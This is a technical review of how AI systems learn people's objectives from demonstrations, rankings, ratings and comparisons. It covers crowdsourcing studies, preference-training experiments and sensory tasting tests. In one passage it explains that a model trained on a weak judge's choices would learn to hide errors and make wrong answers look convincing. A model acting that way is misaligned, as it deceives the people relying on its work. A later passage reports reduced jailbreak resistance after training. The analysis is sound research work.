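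A commuter who avoids the motorway may dislike it or may wrongly believe that it is slow, and a system cannot tell which from her ordinary drives alone. Reddy and colleagues address this problem by first watching people perform tasks with a known objective. If the commuter avoids the motorway even when she has to reach the station as fast as possible, she probably believes that it is slow. The system can then use that belief to interpret her ordinary drives. It needs several such tasks, because with only one it could explain any action by assuming she thought that action led straight to the goal.

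In a simulated grid, a standard method learned accurate objectives when it used estimates of the person's beliefs, but not when it assumed those beliefs were correct. Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play a lunar landing game. The players' estimated beliefs about the game's physics explained their actions better than the real physics did, and the team used these estimates to help the players land. This supports the idea that people act on mistaken beliefs, but the team tested learning unknown objectives only in simulation.

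### Planning errors that reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that people who plan imperfectly can often reveal more about their objective than a perfect planner would. They simulated people with systematic errors, such as ignoring distant rewards or overestimating their control over events, and gave the learner an exact model of each error. In small random environments, all but one of the types of error they tried could make behaviour more informative than perfect planning, at least when the error was set to its most informative strength.

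In their driving simulation, bad planning makes differences in objectives visible in the driver's behaviour. A car has to merge into traffic, and the driver has one of four objectives, so there are two bits to learn. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, and the behaviour reveals only 0.006 bits. The behaviour of a driver who plans three steps ahead reveals one bit, because with a strong enough preference for speed, this driver leaves the road to overtake the car in front.

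The learner can use this extra information only if its model of the person includes the error. When it modelled people with systematic errors as merely noisy, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one grid, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A learner using the Boltzmann rule infers that the person values the small reward almost as much as the large one.

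An approximate model of the person's errors may be enough. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that assumed the right type of error but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed only noise. But Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small, carefully constructed bias in behaviour can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred objective. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

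Misjudging how noisy a person's choices are can do less harm than misjudging how they plan. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites an earlier proof that a learner using the Boltzmann rule can have any wrong value of β, the noise parameter, and still find the best behaviour, given enough demonstrations. A wrong β stretches or shrinks all the learned values together, which does not change which behaviour is best. The 2024 paper also proves that this guarantee fails if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards.

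### Good drivers who want a different style

Even a capable person may demonstrate something other than what they want. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, their own and another student's. The team changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded driving so that the students would not recognise their own.

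Nine of the 15 students preferred a driving style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks, and on average the students preferred more defensive driving than they had shown (p = 0.012). Basu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between driving and riding as a passenger, not to a lack of skill.

The students' preferred style differed significantly from their own on only two of the four tasks, and on one task their average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. The statistical test also counted each task separately although the same 15 people supplied all the data, so the p-value overstates how certain the overall result is.

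Asking the students to describe what they wanted might not have helped much either. On each task, at least 80% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify which style actually was. One student complained that a car left more room than he or she would have, but the car was reproducing that student's own driving. The instruction "drive like me" would have been sincere but misleading. The students' judgments of finished drives revealed a preference that didn't show in their driving or in how they thought they drove.

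### Learning from weak answers in the right order

Comparisons may also help when nobody can produce a good example, because two poor attempts can still show which direction is better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training language models on pairs of answers from weaker models, either to imitate the better answer (supervised fine-tuning) or to prefer it to the worse one (DPO).

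The researchers started with the UltraFeedback dataset and removed every answer written by a model rated close to or above Llama 3.2 3B. They used GPT-4's scores to decide which of the remaining answers was better. In another test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers paired with those of the 3B model. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills.

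| Model and pairs | Before training | After imitating the better answers | After learning to prefer them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, weak answers | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weak answers | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, its own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

The 8B model gained only 0.6 points from the weak answers, but imitating the same answers lowered its score by 7.8 points. Its average fell to 63.2 when Geng and colleagues reversed the pairs, training it to prefer the 3B model's answers to its own.

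In a simpler experiment, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer when asked to include some. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and in some answers it put almost every word in bold. An example to imitate shows how many headings to write, but a comparison shows only that more is better.

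### Matching a much more expensive recipe

Geng and colleagues then tried the method on a realistic scale. They started with an 8B model from the Tülu 3 project that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. Its developers had created their preference data with models of up to 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o choose the better answers, which cost about $10,000 for the judging alone. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B with answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and always labelled the larger model's answer as better.

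The 8B model's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Matching the original data is notable, but the 0.4-point lead means little because the team ran its best setup with five random seeds and reported the highest score. The labels based on size agreed with GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave almost the same average, 62.9.

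Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the preferred answers, was better than the 8B student at competition mathematics. It scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, while the student scored 31.2 before training, so the student could have learned some mathematics from it. Pairing answers from Llama 3.2 3B with answers from Llama 3.2 1B gives a cleaner case. The 3B model scored 75.7 on GSM8K, just below the student's 76.0, but training on these pairs raised the student's score to 81.5.

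To find out how good the answers had to be, the team tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the answers from one to five. The student's results improved as the average gap between the two models' scores widened to about 0.55, then levelled off. When the preferred answers came from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the student, they helped less than the size of the gap would suggest. Once the preferred answers were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little.

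Training the student on pairs in which the preferred answer was better did not always help. The student got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model. DPO had made both answers in these pairs less probable, and since both were much better than the student's own, Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was unlearning good behaviour.

### Why two weak teachers can help

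Geng and colleagues also prove that the method can work in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. The student, the two teachers and the correct rule are each a list of d numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Each model labels an input by which side of a plane it falls on, and a model is more accurate the more closely its arrow lines up with the correct one. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles between the correct arrow and the arrows of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher, respectively.

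Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. With the teachers' arrows scaled to the same length, the difference between them has a component of α_c − α_r along the correct direction. This is positive whenever the better teacher is more accurate, even if both are poor. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. The student improves at first if

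(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀s > 0,

where s measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors overlaps with the student's own errors. If d is large and the teachers' errors are random, s is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help.

However, the student has to stop training at the right time. If none of the errors in this example overlap, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. If training continued indefinitely, it would fall to 57%, below both teachers, because the student would end up pointing along the difference between the two teachers. The proof explains how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student, but the possible gain in this example is far smaller than the six-point gain in the Tülu experiment.

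The result also depends on the teachers' errors being unrelated to the student's. If the better teacher shares the student's misconceptions and the worse one does not, s is positive and may outweigh the useful part.

### Can people judge what they cannot do?

None of these experiments tested human judgment. Models wrote the answers, which were ranked either by GPT-4 or by the size of the model that wrote them. GPT-4 was much stronger than the models whose answers it ranked, whereas a person judging work they could not produce is less capable at the task than whoever produced it. Ranking by size requires no judgment of the answers. People sometimes know something similar about how work was produced, such as that one report took twice as long as another, but often they have only the work itself.

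A person who cannot demonstrate a task well may still be able to compare attempts at it. In robot studies, Ghosal and colleagues' seven participants chose well between paths that they struggled to produce with slippery controls, and the students in Jonnavittula and Losey's study recognised better behaviour than they could demonstrate. Judging also takes skill, but these people understood the task and only had trouble controlling the robot. The studies therefore do not show how well comparisons work when a person does not understand the task.

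Finding a mistake in a long proof or a computer program may require much of the knowledge needed to write it correctly. A person without that knowledge may still notice bad formatting or an absurd conclusion. Suppose such a person compares pairs of answers. In 70% of pairs, the important difference is easy to see, and the person picks the better answer 90% of the time. In the other 30%, the worse answer looks more convincing, and the person picks the better one only 30% of the time. The person is right in 72% of all pairs, but a model trained on these choices would learn to avoid visible mistakes and to make hidden ones look convincing. More choices from the same person would reinforce both behaviors.

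Something similar happened in the Tülu experiment, which had no human judge. Training on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs reduced the student's average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest this happened because the larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, although ranking it higher was correct on most other benchmarks. The original Tülu data also reduced resistance, to 79.1, so the datasets' shared prompts may be partly responsible.

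A direct test would have people attempt a task that is too hard for them and then compare finished attempts whose quality the experimenters know. The experimenters should include both visible and hidden flaws and report results for each kind separately, because a good average could hide a consistent preference for the wrong answer for one kind.

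## Does ranking or rating reveal more than comparing two options?

People who judge finished attempts at a task, rather than performing it, can rank or rate the attempts as well as compare two. Rankings and ratings add less information than they seem to, because some comparisons in a ranking follow from others, and a score depends on how strictly the person uses the scale.

### What a ranking is worth in comparisons

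The Plackett-Luce model applies the Boltzmann rule to each successive choice in a ranking. For three routes, the probability of the order A, B, C is the probability of choosing A from all three times the probability of choosing B from the remaining two:

P(A, B, C) = exp(β·V(A)) / [exp(β·V(A)) + exp(β·V(B)) + exp(β·V(C))] × exp(β·V(B)) / [exp(β·V(B)) + exp(β·V(C))]

Suppose all the options have equal value and β is 1. In a choice among m options, each has probability 1/m, so the Fisher information about one option's value is (1/m)(1 − 1/m), and the total over the m options is 1 − 1/m. A comparison has m = 2 and a total of 1/2, so a choice among m options gives as much information as 2(1 − 1/m) comparisons. The totals are a fair measure because the options are interchangeable and, if the asker spreads the comparisons evenly over the pairs, each format reveals as much about one pair as about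 any other.

Picking the best of four options is therefore worth 1.5 comparisons. Picking the best of the remaining three adds 1.33, and choosing between the last two adds 1, so the full ranking is worth 3.83 comparisons.

| Options in the list | Worth of picking only the best | Worth of a full ranking | Pairs the ranking implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 3.83 | 6 |
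| 5 | 1.60 | 5.43 | 10 |
| 7 | 1.71 | 8.81 | 21 |

Each option added to a ranking provides slightly less information than two comparisons would, no matter how long the list already is. Picking only the best option never provides more information in total than two comparisons would.

Rankings keep most of this benefit when the options differ in value. For the three routes with scaled values of 0, 2 and 4, the best design compares only routes that are next to each other in value, and a ranking of all three is worth about 2.1 of those comparisons. The asker also doesn't need to know the order beforehand, because the commuter works it out while ranking the routes.

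### Why implied pairs are not separate evidence

A ranking of five routes implies ten pairwise preferences, but entering all ten into the Bradley-Terry model as separate answers ignores that some follow from others. If the commuter ranks A above B and B above C, she must also rank A above C. If she had compared three equally good routes in separate pairs, her answers would have formed a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse) a quarter of the time. A ranking cannot contain a circle, so its consistency comes partly from the format and is weak evidence that she is sure.

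Treating a ranking of five options as ten separate comparisons makes the estimates only slightly less precise. When the options have equal value, the Bradley-Terry fit gives as much information as 5.0 real comparisons, compared with 5.4 for the Plackett-Luce fit. But the analyst will report the precision of ten real comparisons. For K options, the true variance is (K + 1)/3 times the reported variance, or twice as large for five options. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true value only 83% of the time.

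Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared fitting a Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings with splitting the rankings into pairs. They proved that, when the objective is a weighted sum of known features, both methods approach the right answer as the data grow, but the Plackett-Luce fit is more efficient in large samples. Someone who only wants the best estimate therefore loses little accuracy by splitting rankings into pairs. Splitting also overstates certainty, which matters more for a system that uses its own uncertainty to choose the next question, because it will stop asking too soon.

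### When a longer list stops paying

So far we have assumed that β is the same for every format. Fisher information about the options' values is proportional to β², so a ranking quickly loses its advantage if a longer list makes people noisier and so lowers β. If β is a third lower when people rank five options than when they compare two, the ranking gives as much information as 2.4 comparisons instead of 5.4.

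Whether 2.4 is still a good result depends on what takes the person's time. If most of the effort goes into reading or watching the options, a ranking of five should be judged against two and a half comparisons, which also show five options. The ranking then reveals more than the comparisons until β falls by 32%. For a ranking of three, a 20% fall is enough to remove the advantage.

Ranking has no advantage over comparing pairs if most of the effort goes into deciding rather than taking in the options. Sorting five options by comparing two at a time takes about seven comparisons on average, even with the most efficient method, but the resulting ranking provides only 5.4 comparisons' worth of information. Rankings therefore suit long documents and videos better than options that people can take in at a glance.

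The model also assumes that people fill the last places as carefully as the first. If they don't, the asker can request only the best two of five, in order, which reveals as much as 3.1 comparisons.

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved that when people pick the best of m items, as answers accumulate, the error shrinks at the same rate for any fixed m, and list length changes it only by a constant factor. Their bounds are too loose to identify the best length, and they note that noise probably grows with m. They also cite psychological research on how few items people can compare at once, including advice to show no more than seven.

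### Comparing whole groups

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from each answer by having people compare groups of short clips of a simulated robot. Their interface arranges the clips in a tree by how similar the movements are. The user picks two groups from the tree, moves or removes any clips that do not fit, and says which group is better.

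Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning trained a one-legged hopping robot for 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes with ordinary comparisons. They produced 86.7% more pairwise preferences with groups, and 10.8% of the preferences from groups were wrong, compared with 12.8% from ordinary comparisons. The robots trained with groups earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for ordinary comparisons, but the difference is not statistically significant with so few participants. The participants rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful, but harder to use.

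The number of preferences overstates how much information the system gains. Saying which of two groups is better is a single comparison and gives at most one bit, however many pairs the system derives from it. Rearranging the groups reveals more, but the derived pairs are still far from independent. When Kompatscher and colleagues used every pair across the two groups, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour, so the researchers used only as many pairs as there were clips in the larger group.

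When they also held the number of derived pairs constant in their simulations, group comparisons chosen by the system led to worse robots than ordinary comparisons did (p = 0.035). Simulated users who chose their own groups did better, but those users could see the true rewards while choosing, which no real person can.

### How much a comparison loses against two scores

A rating seems to have the opposite weakness to a long ranking, since it covers only one option at a time but reports a level and not just an order. The Thurstone model lets us calculate how much that extra detail reveals.

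Suppose the commuter forms a noisy impression of each of two routes, with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the impressions has a variance of 2σ². If she could report both impressions as exact numbers, the difference would carry Fisher information of 1/(2σ²) about the true gap. A comparison reveals only which impression is larger. When the routes are nearly equal in value, the fraction of the information that remains is

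φ(0)² / [Φ(0)(1 − Φ(0))] = (1/2π) / (1/4) = 2/π, or about 64%.

The fraction shrinks as the true gap widens. It is 44% when the gap equals one standard deviation of the noise in the difference, and 13% when it equals two.

With equal noise, a pair of exact ratings is therefore always better than one comparison. But people may be noisier when they rate. Let σ_c be the noise per item in a comparison and σ_r the noise in a rating. For two close options, the comparison carries (2/π)/(2σ_c²) and the pair of ratings carries 1/(2σ_r²). The comparison reveals more if

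σ_c < √(2/π)·σ_r,

which means that its noise per item is below about 80% of the rating noise.

This threshold assumes that only these two options matter. If the asker collects ratings of many options on one shared scale, each rating also helps place its option relative to the others. The 80% threshold then applies to one comparison against one rating. For a comparison to reveal more than two ratings do, its noise would have to be below about 56% of the rating noise.

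A five-point scale keeps at most 92% of the information in an exact score, and only if its steps are slightly narrower than the noise in the person's judgement and centred near the option's value. On a scale that has to cover everything from terrible to excellent, the steps are usually wider, so similar options get the same score. A thumbs up or down keeps at most 64%, the same as a comparison, because it is in effect a comparison with an imaginary borderline option.

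Rankings, like comparisons, have no zero point, so they don't show whether an option is good enough to use. An asker who must decide that may need ratings, even noisy ones.

### Comparing and rating in seven crowdsourced tasks

Ratings carry at least as much information as comparisons if people compare two options by scoring both in their heads, with the same noise as when they rate them. Checking which rating is higher then gives the same information as asking for a comparison. If people compare in some other way, this argument fails, and ratings may carry less information.

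Shah and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 workers and randomly assigned each one to either give every item a number or compare items in pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both sets. Two tasks, judging advertising taglines and search results, had no correct answers, so for these the table shows how often workers disagreed with one another.

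| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
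| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing led to fewer errors than rating in six of the seven tasks, and workers finished sooner in all seven. But the times are for whole tasks, and workers probably gave fewer answers in the comparison version because it put the same questions into pairs. The table therefore does not show that one comparison is faster than one rating.

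*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) also found that direct comparisons follow a different distribution from comparisons derived from ratings, using a statistical test that makes almost no assumptions about how people choose. Both studies suggest that people do not compare two things by mentally scoring each one.

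Comparisons can produce fewer errors than ratings and still reveal less, because they discard detail. If all the pairs in a task are equally hard, the error rates give a rough estimate of the noise. By that estimate, the noise in comparing was 61% of the noise in rating for circles and 66% for piano notes, both clearly below the 80% threshold. It was about 80% for spelling, 85% for ages and 88% for distances, so in those tasks the extra detail in a rating could make up for its noise.

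Shah and colleagues checked this for three tasks by estimating the true values from the answers of five randomly chosen workers. For spelling and piano notes, neither of the two formats estimated the values clearly better. Comparisons recovered the order better, with a rank correlation of 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes and 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling. This fits the theory reasonably well, because comparisons were better for recovering an order but had no clear advantage for estimating values.

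For distances, comparisons had about half the squared error of ratings (0.168 against 0.330), but there is reason to doubt this result. An earlier version of the study, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), reports that 46% of the comparisons derived from distance ratings were wrong, while the later version reports 20%. Both versions give the same estimates from five workers. The ratings in those estimates had a rank correlation with the truth of only 0.085, which fits an error rate of 46% much better than one of 20%. The later version may therefore have corrected the error rate without updating the estimates.

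The theoretical part of the study uses minimax analysis to find the smallest error that any method can guarantee in the worst case. With n answers about d items, the squared error per item is proportional to d/n in both formats. A larger project therefore favours neither format, and the choice depends on the noise and on how far apart the items are.

The analysis doesn't establish how much less noisy comparisons have to be, because the upper and lower limits in the 2014 version differ by a factor of at least 400,000. The 80% threshold gives that number, but only for items of similar value. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise before choosing a format, by collecting a few answers in each format on items with known values.

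### Raters with different standards

Ratings from several people are also hard to combine, because one person's four out of five may be another's three, and the asker usually does not know who rates more strictly.

*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) isolates this problem in a model where everyone agrees on the order of the items and nobody makes mistakes. Each person gives a thumbs up to every item above a personal threshold, which the asker does not know, and a thumbs down to the rest. A person's ratings show which of two items is better only if that person's threshold lies between the two.

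They proved that an almost perfect ranking of n items requires on the order of n² people, each giving at least one rating. Sorting the items by comparisons takes on the order of n log n answers. For 100 items, if the items and thresholds are spread in the same way, their formula gives an average total error, summed over all items, of up to about 20 places with 1,000 raters and about two with 10,000. One person who made no mistakes could sort the same items with fewer than 700 comparisons.

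A perfect ranking takes infinitely many raters on average, because two items can be so close in value that almost nobody's threshold falls between them, and these rare cases dominate the average. Finer scales help in proportion to the number of steps between ratings, so a five-point scale needs a quarter as many people as a thumbs up or down. The number of people also depends on where the thresholds are. If the thresholds are spread evenly across the range but the items are spread evenly across only its top half, the asker needs twice as many people as if the items covered the whole range.

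This model assumes comparisons are free of noise, which makes them look better than they are, since real people cannot reliably order two items that are almost equal. With noise, the number of comparisons needed to separate a close pair grows with the inverse square of the gap. The result is more convincing about the strengths of ratings. A number of raters proportional to the number of items is enough to place each item within a few positions of its true rank, though getting a finer order from ratings takes many more raters.

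### Rating first and comparing later

If ratings are good for putting items in a rough order and comparisons are good for separating items that are close, someone with a fixed budget for questions could use both. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that learns from both. It treats each rating as a comparison with a borderline item, whose value it also estimates.

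In the first simulations, the system chose at random from 100 items, and a comparison took the same effort as a rating. Mixing the two formats brought no benefit, and comparisons alone did slightly better. The team then gave a few items extreme values, made each comparison take as much effort as three or eight ratings, and measured accuracy mainly on the best items. The system also collected the ratings first and used them to focus the comparisons on items that seemed good.

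Under these conditions, mixing the two formats did best. In one test, the weighted correlation with the true values was around 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with both. It stayed near 0.9 as long as each format received at least a tenth of the budget.

That test had a budget equal to 100,000 ratings for 100 items, far more than most projects can collect. When the system used only comparisons, it had no earlier ratings to help it choose pairs, so it chose them at random. Part of the benefit therefore came from choosing pairs well, which a system can also do by learning from its earlier comparisons.

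*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) describes a test that is fairer because every version of the method could adapt to earlier answers. The task was to pick the best few of 10 to 160 items, such as job applicants, with a budget of only four ratings per item. Each comparison counted as two or three ratings. The simulated evaluators correctly rated a random item thumbs up or down 75% of the time, and picked the better of two random items 85% of the time.

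After each answer, the algorithm chose the rating or comparison it expected to reduce uncertainty around the cutoff the most per unit of budget. Near the end of the budget, it switched to questions that could immediately change the selection. When it had to pick two of 40 items, it used most of the first half of the budget on ratings. It spread these almost evenly at first, then concentrated on the promising items. In the second half, it gradually moved to comparisons between items close to the cutoff.

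Goldberger and Rudi measured how much less valuable the selected items were than the true best ones. This loss was 1.34 to 15.9 times as large with ratings alone as with a mix of ratings and comparisons, because ratings distinguish poorly between similar items. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mix when each comparison used as much of the budget as two ratings. When each used as much as three, the loss grew by 57% to 167% for comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% for the mix, which could replace some comparisons with ratings.

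A much simpler plan used the first half of the budget for ratings and the second half for comparisons. It did worse than the full method in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%, and the two exceptions could be due to chance. It may still be good enough for someone who does not want to build an adaptive system.

How much the comparisons help depends on the accuracies that Goldberger and Rudi assumed, which imply that the noise per item is only about half as large in a comparison as in a rating. One comparison then reveals as much about which of two borderline items is better as nearly four pairs of ratings, but costs no more than three single ratings. In the crowdsourced tasks, rough estimates put the noise per item in a comparison at 61% to 88% of that in a rating. With evaluators like those, comparisons would have less of an advantage, and ratings should get a larger share of the budget.

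## What have tasting panels shown about how to ask?

How to divide a budget between ratings and comparisons depends on how noisy people's answers are in each format, and food scientists have studied that noise for decades. When a company changes a recipe, it can test whether customers will notice by questioning a tasting panel in many ways. The same people can taste the same two products and answer a different type of question each time. Because the company knows which product is in which cup, it can mark every answer right or wrong, which is seldom possible when the question is about a person's objective.

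Sensory scientists use the Thurstone model to put results from different question formats on one scale, d′ (d-prime), which is the gap between two products' average impressions divided by the standard deviation of a single impression. *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* (Christensen, 2023) gives the formulas that turn d′ into a share of correct answers for four common formats. For a choice between two cups, the formula is Φ(d′/√2), so a taster with a d′ of 1 picks the stronger cup 76% of the time. If the model is right, changing the format can change the share of correct answers but not d′, which depends only on the taster and the products.

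### Two questions about the same three cups

Suppose a taster has three cups of lemonade. Two contain the usual recipe and the third is slightly sweeter, with a d′ of 1. The taster is right 63% of the time when asked which cup is sweetest, but only 42% when asked which is the odd one out. Guessing would be right 33% of the time for either question.

The difference comes from what the taster has to do with the three impressions. To name the sweetest cup, the taster picks the largest impression, which Christensen calls skimming. The share of right answers is

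∫ φ(x − d′)Φ(x)² dx,

where φ(x − d′) is the probability density of the sweeter cup's impression at x, and Φ(x)² is the chance that both of the other impressions are below x.

To name the odd one out, the taster has to find the two cups that seem most alike and name the one left over. Suppose the two ordinary cups give impressions of −0.4 and 1.0, and the sweeter cup gives 1.5. The taster correctly names the sweeter cup as the sweetest, but wrongly names the first ordinary cup as the odd one out, because 1.0 and 1.5 are the closest pair.

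This matters a great deal for the size of the panel. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d′ = 1 and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If g is the share of right answers from guessing and p the share at d′ = 1, the normal approximation in Christensen's documentation gives the number of answers as

n = [(0.84√(p(1 − p)) + 1.64√(g(1 − g))) / (p − g)]².

For the sweetest cup, this is (1.18/0.300)², or 16 answers after rounding up. For the odd one out, it is (1.19/0.0847)², or 198 answers. The table shows the same calculation for six formats.

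| Task | Right by guessing | Right at d′ = 1 | Answers needed | Cups tasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the sweeter of two cups | 50% | 76% | 21 | 42 |
| Pick the sweetest of three cups | 33% | 63% | 16 | 48 |
| Pick the two sweeter cups of four (specified tetrad) | 17% | 46% | 13 | 52 |
| Sort four cups into two matching pairs (tetrad) | 33% | 49% | 56 | 224 |
| Pick the odd one out of three (triangle) | 33% | 42% | 198 | 594 |
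| Pick which of two cups matches a reference cup (duo-trio) | 50% | 58% | 226 | 678 |

These numbers are slightly too low, because the approximation is rough for small panels. In Christensen's example, a triangle test with d′ = 0.9, the approximation gives 291 answers and the exact calculation gives 297. In the exact calculation, the chance of detecting the difference drops to 77% at 300 answers, because the number of right answers needed for significance goes up in whole steps. The chance stays above 80% only from 318 answers onwards.

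The odd-one-out question wastes fewer answers if the company already knows there is a difference and wants to measure it. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (2024) works through ten formats, most with d′ close to 1. After 100 answers, the standard error of d′ is 0.17 when tasters pick the strongest of three and 0.31 when they pick the odd one out, so the odd-one-out question needs about 3.5 times as many answers for equal precision, rather than twelve times as many. It does worst with small differences. At d′ = 0.5, tasters name the sweetest cup 48% of the time but the odd one only 36%, which is hard to tell from the 33% expected from guessing.

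The plain two-cup choice is the most precise of the six formats in the table when precision is measured per cup instead of per answer. Based on the variances in the same paper, it gives about 10% more information about d′ per cup than picking the strongest of three, and nearly four times as much as the triangle test.

Asking whether two cups are the same or different does even worse, because tasters also differ in how readily they say "same". In the paper's example, tasters say "same" for 27 of 100 identical pairs and 21 of 100 different pairs. This implies a d′ of 1.02, but the standard error is 0.52 even after 200 pairs. Without the identical pairs for comparison, the 79 different pairs correctly called "different" would look like excellent discrimination.

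### Does d′ really stay the same?

The evidence for a common scale comes from experiments that change only the question. In *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, Frijters (1980) gave 18 people sets of three scented paper strips, two of them alike. On separate occasions, they were asked to pick the odd strip, the strongest or the weakest. For the strongest scent in the experiment, they correctly picked the odd strip 57% of the time and the strongest strip 78% of the time.

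Frijters then plotted d′ against concentration. For every tenfold increase in concentration, d′ rose by 3.90 when people named the odd strip and by 3.56 when they named the strongest or weakest. The difference is not statistically significant, but its standard error is about 0.33, so the true slopes could differ by a quarter.

A larger set of trials shows the same pattern. *sensR part1 examples*, a teaching script from the Technical University of Denmark, lists counts from eight studies that asked both questions about the same products. In total, tasters found the odd sample in 890 of 1,797 trials (50%) and the strongest in 1,314 of 1,797 (73%). Sensory scientists call this difference Gridgeman's paradox.

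An older way of correcting for guesswork assumes that some tasters always notice the difference and the rest always guess. In the first study, tasters correctly identified the odd sample 21 times out of 45 and the strongest sample 32 times out of 45. From these counts, the older method estimates that 20% of people can tell the products apart using the first question and 57% using the second. The same counts give d′ values of 1.29 and 1.28. In all eight studies, the two d′ values are within 0.1 of each other.

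Ignoring the decision rule can also lead researchers to wrong conclusions about people. In earlier studies, people were given two cups of distilled water and one of tap water. They chose the tap water as their favourite more consistently than they identified it as the odd one, and some researchers concluded that people's preferences are more sensitive than their ability to detect differences. *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity* attributes the result to the tasks' different decision rules. In a new experiment, two of the preference tasks had the same structure as the odd-one-out task, and people did no better on them than on naming the odd cup.

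The same mistake is easy to make with β. Suppose the lemonade taster answers correctly 42% of the time, and an analyst fits a model in which people pick the largest of three impressions. The model will give a d′ of about 0.3 instead of 1, so the taster will seem more than three times as noisy as they are.

### What a further cup costs

The tetrad test needs far fewer answers than the triangle test, although tasters don't know what to look for in either. In a tetrad test, the taster sorts four cups into two similar pairs, which only requires separating the two weakest impressions from the two strongest. The answer is right if both cups of one recipe end up in the same pair. In a triangle test, the taster has to judge whether the middle of three impressions is closer to the weakest or the strongest.

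The tetrad test has this advantage only if a fourth cup leaves the taster's perception of the others unchanged. But the palate tires and adapts, and each new taste interferes with the memory of the last, which adds noise and lowers d′. Tetrad and triangle tests have the same guessing rate, so they are equally powerful when they produce the same share of right answers. Tasters answer correctly 42% of the time in the triangle test at a d′ of 1, and in the tetrad test at a d′ of 0.70. The advantage therefore disappears if the fourth cup lowers d′ by 30%, which corresponds to doubling the variance of each impression. If the expense depends on the number of cups rather than answers, a 24% drop is enough, because each tetrad answer takes four cups instead of three.

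*A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children* (Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul, 2012) measured this loss directly. The children's d′ was lower with four samples than with three, but not by enough to cancel the tetrad test's advantage. In *The observed variance of dʹ estimates* (Hautus, van Hout and colleagues, 2022), seven judges tasted orange-flavoured water in tetrad tests, triangle tests and a two-sample choice with a reminder of the reference. Average d′ did not differ significantly between the methods, but with so few judges, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss.

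Hautus and colleagues found that estimates of d′ varied less with the two-sample choice than with either of the other formats when the samples were hard to tell apart. The three formats were equally reliable when the samples were easy to tell apart.

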